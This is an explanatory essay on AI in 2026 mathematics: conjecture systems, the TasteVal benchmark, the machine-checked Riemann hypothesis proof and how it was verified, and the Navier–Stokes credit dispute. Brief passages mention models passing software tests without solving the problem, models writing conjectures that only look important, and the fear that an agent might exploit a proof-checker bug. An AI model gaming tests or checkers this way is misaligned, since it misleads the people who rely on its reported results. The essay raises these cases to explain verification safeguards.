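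Other systems have focused on producing conjectures in bulk or screening them. LeanConjecturer (2025) writes conjectures in Lean and filters out malformed or trivial ones. HypothesiX, introduced in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), makes conjectures about patterns among prime numbers and tries to measure how far each is from trivial. But a conjecture can be far from trivial and still be dull. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) says that earlier systems for conjecture-making and automated research did not directly aim for problems of high taste.

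*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents EvoAbstract, the closest thing so far to a theory machine. It addresses AM's weakness of relying on fixed rules by writing its own measures of how interesting a concept is. In elementary number theory and finite fields (number systems with finitely many members), these measures led to significantly better discoveries than hand-written ones.

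*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) set a harder test, based on the Euler characteristic. For a solid with flat faces, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a square pyramid gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The system had to produce two definitions of this quantity and relate them meaningfully. It succeeded, and in the process it rediscovered, within limits, the idea of homology, a way of counting the holes in a shape.

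Homology is a much deeper idea than anything AM found. But the developers chose the Euler characteristic knowing it had already proved fruitful, and a system that reaches a famous idea might not recognise an equally good one that nobody has had yet. It is also unclear how to test for this. The First Proof organisers think finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI could do it.

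### TasteVal

Taste is easier to test in AI research, where an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems in areas such as choosing training data for language models. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. A model that needed 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour score counted as twice as efficient.

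Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. There were only eight problems, so the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' had doubled about every 15 months.

This is evidence that models can judge which approach to try next and which to drop, a kind of judgement that Gowers thought in August they lacked in mathematics. But the experimenters in TasteVal usually learned within ten minutes how good a solution was, whereas a half-finished proof has no score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The TasteVal result probably applies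 best to mathematics with a number to improve, such as the search for a larger set or a sharper bound.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None of these contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Evidently, both people and models could do well by combining known ideas skillfully and had little reason to invent new ones. The problems were also chosen for them, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal does not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, which may be improving more slowly.

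### Can a machine learn to choose problems?

Some mathematicians see this gap as the part of the subject that will stay human. Panidapu points out in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that benchmarks start from questions and concepts that mathematicians have already worked out. People develop the intuition for finding good questions over years, partly by being wrong. At 13, Panidapu, now a mathematics student, was convinced that a bit of hard thinking before bed would be enough to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It takes experience to tell a question like that from one a beginner could answer.

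This explains how people acquire taste, but a model might acquire it differently. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) uses the results that mathematicians single out in papers and formal libraries as a proxy for what interests them. These choices were largely shared and predictable. Individual authors had their own preferences but, surprisingly, subfields did not. Anthropic found a fair amount of agreement in AI safety too. It built a benchmark from 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that a researcher would agree with its verdict on which proposal was better 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

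That is probably enough agreement to train a model on. Predicting which published theorems people will single out is still much easier than proposing a new one, because mathematicians have already left the dullest possibilities out of their papers. A model rewarded for approval or citations might also learn to write conjectures that only look important, much as models have learned to pass software tests without solving the problem.

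It would be better to reward a question for what it eventually led to, but finding that out can take a very long time. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sanderson discussed how it can take a century to learn whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one. Von Neumann gives the examples of differential geometry and group theory, which mathematicians developed for their own sake. Physicists found important uses for one after about a decade and for the other after about a century.

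A software company learns much sooner whether it has built the right thing. It can show half its customers a new order page and the other half the old one, and know within a week or so which sells more. If nobody wants the product, the company runs out of money. Users and markets make mistakes, but their verdict doesn't depend on the programmers' own taste, whereas mathematicians mostly have to ask other mathematicians. But even at OpenAI, where agents do much of the research work, people still set the priorities, so quick feedback has not been enough to automate the choice of what to build.

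Proof machines do give mathematicians one new kind of quick feedback. A model can try to prove or refute a conjecture as soon as someone proposes it, and discard it if it is false or follows in a few lines. That would have eliminated most of Wang's printout. But this test shows only that the remaining conjectures are difficult, and difficult questions are easy to invent. For example, nobody can work out the digit of π in position 10^(10^100), and hardly anyone would want to know it.

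Another argument for human taste applies however capable machines become. If a theorem matters because people find it illuminating, then people remain the judges of which theorems matter. That seems right, but people also judge novels without being able to write them. Mathematicians might likewise only choose among the questions and theories that machines produce, which would be a smaller job than they have now.

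Gowers thinks even that job may not last. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a July 2026 post about a statement of mathematical values, he writes that whenever someone suggests a role that humans will keep, part of him asks, "why do you think that AI wouldn't be able to do it?" He also doubts that there is a single proper way to evaluate mathematics, because two mathematicians can judge a result's significance very differently without either being clearly wrong. This makes it hard to say what perfect taste would be, for a person or a machine.

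That question isn't evidence that AI will be able to do it, but confident answers have soon looked wrong. Panidapu recalls that in 2025 the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed a forecast of world-class AI mathematicians within a year as "pure fantasy", and models were producing research-level proofs by the end of that year. Panidapu expects models to create truly novel mathematics soon. Gowers expects AI to eventually overtake people at posing problems, building theories and formulating definitions. He thinks this could happen within two or three years, but he doesn't rule out that people will be able to do interesting mathematics with AI for quite a bit longer.

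## The Riemann hypothesis: a machine-checked proof without a readable explanation

The Riemann hypothesis had been among the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than a century, so picking it out took no unusual taste. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. A day later the people best placed to check the proof were confident it was correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it.

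### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers thin out in a regular way. Near a large number x, roughly one number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near a trillion, that is about one in 28. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of 37,607,950,281 primes up to a trillion. The true count is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is only 38,263 too high. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in such estimates grows hardly faster than the square root of x. For a trillion, it implies an error of at most about 1.1 million.

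Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

When s is 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part 1/2. Each of them adds a wave to the error in the prime count, which grows roughly like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. If every real part is 1/2, every wave grows roughly like √x, but a single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually cause far larger errors.

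The generalised Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which give the terms of the sum different weights. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes one that gives weight +1 to numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, −1 to those that leave remainder 3, and 0 to even numbers. The generalised hypothesis implies that primes are spread very evenly between remainders 1 and 3.

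*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They were willing to build on the hypothesis because computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros and because so much followed from it. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime. In a later, sharper version, a 300-digit number has to pass fewer than a million quick trials, but only the generalised Riemann hypothesis guaranteed that every non-prime would fail at least one. In 2002 mathematicians found a test that did not need the hypothesis, but many other results still depended on it.

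### Seventeen million lines of Lean

In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic reported in August, someone asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and it improved a related result instead. Alpöge, an expert, directed the successful attempt. He had wanted to work on the hypothesis since he was a student, and had learned whatever number theory he thought it might need. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. Claude then made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

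The proof is modeled on an argument about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns equations in finite number systems. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions such equations have. He built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (x − 3)^5 has a zero at 3 that counts five times. Counted this way, a polynomial cannot have more zeros than its highest power. If the highest power is 1,000 and each solution counts five times, there are at most 200 solutions.

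Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude built a substitute out of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested linking about √X of them in a chain to study the primes up to X. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the rest of the proof into three steps. First, the chains give an upper limit, only slightly larger than √x, on a certain weighted sum over primes. Second, a zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum over that limit, so no such zero exists. Third, any zero with real part below 1/2 would have a mirror image above it, so none of those exist either.

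Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him towards the end, and that he has little mastery of one of the main subjects the proof uses. The first step in his timeline dates from 6 October, about six weeks before the release. This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline. But by this account he had a larger role than anyone had in most of OpenAI's October proofs, since those came from a single prompt.

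The proof is so long partly because it uses so much other mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code relies on nothing outside mathlib, so it also has to prove any earlier results it needs that mathlib lacked.

Alpöge also had a version in ordinary mathematical language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page would take about four years of full-time work. Its first theorem opened by stating that a number other than 1/2 is either more or less than 1/2. He decided that posting this version would be inappropriate and released only the Lean code.

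### How mathematicians checked it

Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove what its author says it proves. To guard against this, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on his blog Xena eight days before the release. The day after the release, the Lean and mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions for Alpöge's proof.

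Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what it should. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. It requires that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Lean gives the zeta function a value there, although the function is undefined at that point. Alpöge did not write this definition, so neither he nor Claude could have made the statement easier to prove.

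Next, someone has to compile the code, which means having Lean process all 175,187 files and report any errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people did this and obtained identical copies of the full proof, but do not name them. One was Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, whose *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records no errors. He also confirmed that his copy of mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the library.

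The third question is whether the code proves that exact statement. Lean code can redefine a familiar name or symbol, so a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" may be a different statement. Community members wrote the statement in a separate file that used only mathlib. Two independent programs, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that the statement matched Alpöge's theorem, including the definitions the theorem depends on.

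A proof can also assume what it is supposed to establish. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and then prove the hypothesis in one line by citing the axiom. Sutherland ran Lean's command for listing every axiom behind a theorem and found only the three that ordinary Lean mathematics uses. The first lets a proof treat equivalent statements as interchangeable, the second lets it pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets it treat equivalent objects as equal. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports getting the same list in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

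Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. This worry had grown in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that discoveries of bugs in the kernel and other checkers spiked once AI models became good at finding them. He had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug without being asked to, but people feared that an agent might find doing so easier than writing a proof.

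Running several checkers by different programmers helps, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had also just written a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians assume. The Lean kernel, con-leche and several other checkers all accepted Alpöge's proof. Con-leche took three and a quarter minutes on Sutherland's machine, and an independent checker called nanoda took 28.

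Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude, which had helped write the proof, to run their checks. This is much less of a problem than if they had asked Claude to read the proof and judge whether it was right, because the checkers are ordinary programs whose results anyone can reproduce. Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the classical Riemann hypothesis, in a statement endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean. The release also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, and Sutherland and Rubinstein found that the code proves those too. Because mathlib had no definition of the generalised hypothesis, the release supplied its own wording. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checked that wording clause by clause and found one small choice essential. Two of the statements cover only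 zeros with real part strictly above 0, and they would be false if they included real part 0, where some L-functions have genuine zeros. Rubinstein has explained why the wording expresses the generalised hypothesis correctly. The evidence for the generalised hypothesis is therefore strong, though fewer people have examined the release's wording than mathlib's.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

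A small example shows why people still have to read the definitions. The official website of Lean defines a prime as a number above 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides. The first line below says this. In the second, someone has accidentally swapped k and n in one place:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n  -- right
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → n < k → ¬ k ∣ n  -- wrong
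```

The second line requires that no *larger* number divides n. That is always true, so every number above 1 now counts as prime, including 9 and 98. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, can then be proved in one line by writing n as 2 + (n − 2), so 100 is 2 + 98.

The code would compile, use only standard axioms and pass every checker, because each step of the proof is valid. A program that compared the theorem with a correct statement of Goldbach's conjecture would catch the mistake, but somebody would have to write that statement first.

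Wrong definitions are dangerous when they make a theorem too easy to prove. Those that make it false are less dangerous. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Lean would reject any proof of this version, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false.

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually safe in this respect, because its statement is short and rests on definitions that people had already checked. Other theorems need far more reading. The start-up Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions matter to that theorem's statement. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked some of the most important of these definitions. He also found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code did not state the paper's main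 theorem in Lean. OpenAI had never said that they did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume so.

### Certainty and explanation

Adding up odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. Algebra can prove this. The odd number after the first n is 2n + 1, so if the first n add up to n², the first n + 1 add up to n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². The proof is complete, but a reader can follow every step and still wonder where the squares come from. We can also draw n² dots in a square and add an L-shaped border along two sides. The border has n dots on each side and one in the corner, 2n + 1 in all, and completes the next square. Both arguments prove the theorem, but the picture makes it obvious why it is true and suggests trying the same thing with cubes.

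Alpöge's proof is an extreme case of certainty without explanation. Twelve referees spent years checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture and stopped when they were 99 per cent certain, whereas several programs checked every step of this proof within about a day. Mathematicians had already accepted machine-checked proofs that nobody could read, so rejecting this one would be inconsistent. It is a proof in the sense that mathematicians can now rely on the theorem.

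The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) calls the release a major departure from traditional methods. It argues that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The last point is weak, because the group made it before the Lean community had published its checks, and no mathematician can be fully certain of a long human proof either. The point about understanding is accurate, and Alpöge says much the same. The point about responsibility is harder to answer. Anyone can recheck the code, so readers don't have to take an author's word that it is correct, but they have nobody to ask why a step is there or which ideas are new.

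In Thurston's account, knowledge in people's minds comes first and documents support it. Here the document came first, and mathematicians then had to start working out what they knew. On the day of the release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last.

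Companies have long run software that nobody understands, and a bank can depend for decades on a program after everyone who wrote it has retired. This is fine while the program works, but it becomes a problem when somebody needs to change it. Mathematicians can use the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way. Anyone whose theorem assumes the hypothesis can now drop that assumption without reading the Lean proof. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem has to understand the proof, much as a programmer has to understand the bank's code before changing it.

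Most mathematicians who care about the Riemann hypothesis want to know what made it provable. They had expected it to be true, so they learn less from having that confirmed than they would from understanding the proof. New methods were a large part of what they hoped to get from it.

### Making the proof readable

The proof shrank quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version with the same five theorems. The compact edition had about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and a more readable one had about 300,000. A day later, Rubinstein reported that the compact edition had passed all his checks, including those run with six different kernels. Programmers call this kind of rewriting refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. It is usually risky in a large program because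 tests may miss something that has broken, but Lean can confirm that the new code still proves the same theorems.

The 76,000 lines of code do not replace a paper, so Rubinstein is writing an explanation of the proof for the zeta function alone, in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. His first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements. It does not fully prove any of them, so for now it is a guide to the proof rather than a readable version of it. Readers will also need to check the finished text separately, because Lean has verified only the code.

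Alpöge intends to study the argument properly, lecture on it and write it up, and he expects much shorter versions to follow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years. The speed of Sernau's rewrite suggests that parts of the work could go faster, although it is much easier to check that code has been shortened than that an idea has been made clear.

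Under the old system, whoever wrote the explanation would get far less credit than whoever proved the theorem. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that mathematicians have used proofs as a proxy for understanding, and that the proxy loses its value when a machine can produce proofs without understanding. He proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned. The Riemann hypothesis would be an ideal place to try this, because the proof would already exist and nearly everyone would want the explanation.

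Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page attempt at a completely different proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explained that Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI and that Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been studying it for months. They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing anything.

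About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. The Chinese news service 财联社 (2026) reported in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* that one key calculation might be wrong and that another deduction failed. The draft also had only a placeholder for the statement and proof of its central theorem. Masullo, who had worked on the proof for about 12 years, said the draft was not ready to circulate and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

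Masullo's readers could argue about his ideas on the first day, whereas Alpöge's could confirm that he was right before they knew most of his ideas. The comparison is unfair, because Masullo's work was an unfinished draft and Alpöge's was a finished formal proof.

### The Clay prize

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of the rules, a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. Kowalski (2026), in *Clay Institute Won't Rush the Riemann Prize*, interprets the rules as requiring a journal paper and a person to receive the money. There is no paper yet, so the two years have not begun. If a journal published one at the end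 of 2027, the institute could not award the prize until the end of 2029.

The Clay Institute responded to the proof on 4 December in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026), it called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but also asked for rigorous human understanding. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that, in the institute's view, formal verification alone does not meet the rules.

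When the institute announced the prizes, it had little reason to separate acceptance from understanding, because mathematicians normally accepted a proof only after some of them had understood it. Many mathematicians accept Alpöge's proof but understand very little of it. The institute could have argued that a proof checked by several independent programs met the purpose of the rule. Instead it asked for both acceptance and understanding, which is closer to what mathematicians originally wanted from a solution.

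The rules also affect who might share the money. Claude cannot receive it, but Alpöge could. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted one of the rules in September while discussing another of the seven problems. If a solution depends crucially on insights someone has already published, the institute may mention that work in the prize citation or recommend including its author in the award. This rule will be difficult to apply to a proof that draws on half a century of number theory, because people can't say which earlier insights were crucial until they understand the argument.

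Someone other than Alpöge may write the account that satisfies the institute. Perelman's preprints, which also settled the Poincaré conjecture, another of the seven problems, are a partial precedent. In 2010, after other mathematicians had written out the details, the institute offered him the prize, which he also turned down.

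## Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists' declaration: solving problems and understanding them

Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another of the Clay Institute's problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move. Lean had checked this proof too, but it came with a 166-page paper that mathematicians could start reading. Many were angry about how the company had gone about it.

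### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid that cannot be compressed they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The second line means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out of it.

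Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations every day, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by evening out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but not that they stay smooth. A real fluid consists of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so the answer has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

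Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the prize problem, which lists four statements. Proving any one of them solves the problem. Statement A is that with no outside force, every flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever. Statement C is that some flow that starts smooth breaks down under some smooth outside force. (B and D are the same claims for a space that repeats itself in every direction.) A and C could both have been true, because only C allows a force.

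### A vortex that speeds up as it shrinks

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on a limited region. The total energy stays bounded, but the fluid's maximum speed becomes infinite at time 1.

The singularity forms in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin column. If τ is the time left, the core of the vortex has roughly

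radius τ^(1/2), length τ^(1/2 − h), speed τ^(−1/2 − h)

where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Each time τ shrinks by a factor of 100, the radius shrinks by a factor of 10 and the speed rises by slightly more than 10. The volume shrinks by nearly 1,000. Kinetic energy depends on volume times speed squared, so the energy of the core falls by a factor of about nine or ten even as the fluid in it moves faster and faster.

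Such a flow is easy to write down, because one can choose almost any flow, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force f. But this force usually becomes infinite along with the speed, and the problem forbids an infinite force. In OpenAI's vortex, the force becomes infinite in a ring where the core joins the calmer fluid outside.

The agents fixed this by adding ripples in the ring. A tiny force starts each ripple, which then grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers, until viscosity damps it. The ripples average out to zero but still transfer momentum. If fluid moving outwards spins a little faster than its surroundings and fluid moving inwards spins a little slower, both carry spin outwards. The agents arranged two families of ripples so that this transfer of momentum cancels the infinite part of the force.

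Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) soon showed why OpenAI's construction needs a force, which some people may regard as a loophole. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, they considered an analytic force, meaning one whose values in any small region determine it everywhere. A force of zero is analytic. With an analytic force, the velocity would be analytic too. OpenAI's flow is perfectly symmetric near the axis, so if it were analytic, it would have to be symmetric everywhere and could have no ripples. They also proved that a symmetric flow with these growth rates never breaks down. So nobody could adapt OpenAI's proof to the equations without a force just by setting the force to zero.

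Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, solved the harder problem on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. They guided Claude to a breakdown with no outside force, according to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (Zhang, 2026), and released a Lean proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls their result stronger than OpenAI's because it shows that statement A is false. The flow is also different, repeating the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, with a speed that grows only like τ^(−1/2).

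### The race in September

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found the proof. On 1 September staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to find a solution of the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity, that breaks down without an external force. This made Navier–Stokes look the most promising, so OpenAI moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups.

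A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version in another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars, compared with the $2,000 the company had quoted for its results in August.

The rumour had come from the work of Alpöge and Buckmaster. They had spent about a year extending a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, who build a singular flow in infinitely many layers. As Tao (2026) explains, each layer amplifies a smaller, finer one, which takes over at the right moment and amplifies the next. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but in the original version the combined force was rough. In August Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI models to get a smooth force for the Euler equations.

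They were still rewriting the proof when they learned that OpenAI had heard about it. They released their results just before midnight on 7 September, 12 hours ahead of OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI says it had offered them a joint announcement, and acknowledges that they were first to the result for the Euler equations with a force.

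The pair had used OpenAI's models, among others, in their research. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data. The proofs differ substantially, which is some evidence that the agents did not copy. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

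If they decide they can't, mathematics may become more secretive. In the sixteenth century, as *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* recounts, Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano how to solve cubic equations only after Cardano had sworn an oath. Mathematicians later gave up this secrecy because publishing first became the way to get credit. When a company can spend millions of dollars acting on a rumour, it is risky for mathematicians to tell colleagues what they are working on.

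OpenAI's paper also left out the most relevant earlier work, by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. It has a section on previous research and 16 references, but cites neither of them. It is hard to establish how much the agents drew on their work. OpenAI's vortex core becomes singular by itself and the smaller ripples only repair the force, whereas in the layered method the ripples drive the breakdown. But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been publishing work on singular flows with outside forces for several years. If a human expert had submitted a paper on the subject without citing them, a referee would have objected.

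Programmers have a partial safeguard here, because most open-source licences require anyone who copies code to keep the author's copyright notice, and a search can often find the copied lines. Mathematicians can reuse an idea from a proof in completely different notation and settings, so someone who knows the field has to look for its source.

### The declaration

On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, which they say harms mathematics.

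The medallists, much like Sanderson, regard solving famous problems as a proxy for understanding. They argue that a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, because nobody could find one without it. Mathematicians then discussed the solution at length and turned a few of its ideas into tools that everyone uses. But a model can solve a problem without the insight. The medallists fear that if companies produce true-or-false answers ever faster, they could "destroy fertile ground" from which new ideas would have grown.

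The medallists also say that companies announce solutions in a rush, which leaves no time to write them up properly, pick out the new methods or cite earlier work. They add that an idea produced by a model never becomes "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians develop it and teach it to others. They consider students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession, and say that both need time and human contact.

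The declaration makes no specific demands. It says that mathematicians, companies and society must deal with these issues urgently, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

### Three replies

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, he begins with a story that supports the medallists. When he was about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes:

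| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between the gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the last row is always constant and equals n! for nth powers (1 × 2 × ... × n, which is 6 for cubes). This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand the topic far better when teachers later covered it.

Gowers disagrees with the claim that understanding is the primary goal and solving problems only a means to it. *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay he wrote about 25 years earlier, describes a spectrum of mathematicians. Those at one end want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while those at the other end want above all to understand and value problems because they lead to understanding. Gowers, who counts himself among the problem-solvers, thinks mathematics has benefited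 from having both, and he did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong.

Gowers says that Jacob Tsimerman, who also did not sign, has a very similar attitude, and he found significant overlap between his own views and a post that Daniel Litt published on 13 September. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and worries that the community will split bitterly over it. He has had early and free access to OpenAI's models, but says the company has never paid him.

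Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. After geometry, mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, and later computer-assisted proofs. They also routinely use theorems they have never fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In his view, building on machine proofs therefore adds to what mathematicians can do, and may make them think harder about which results are worth understanding.

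Nguyen is right that understanding is selective. But for the classification, different people understood different parts, and a newcomer could ask them. When OpenAI released its proof, nobody had said publicly that they had read all of it. His other comparison is with finding longitude at sea. That was once a great scientific problem, and satellite navigation now solves it for anyone with a phone. But while a sailor needs only the position, hardly anyone needs only the fact that an idealised fluid can break down.

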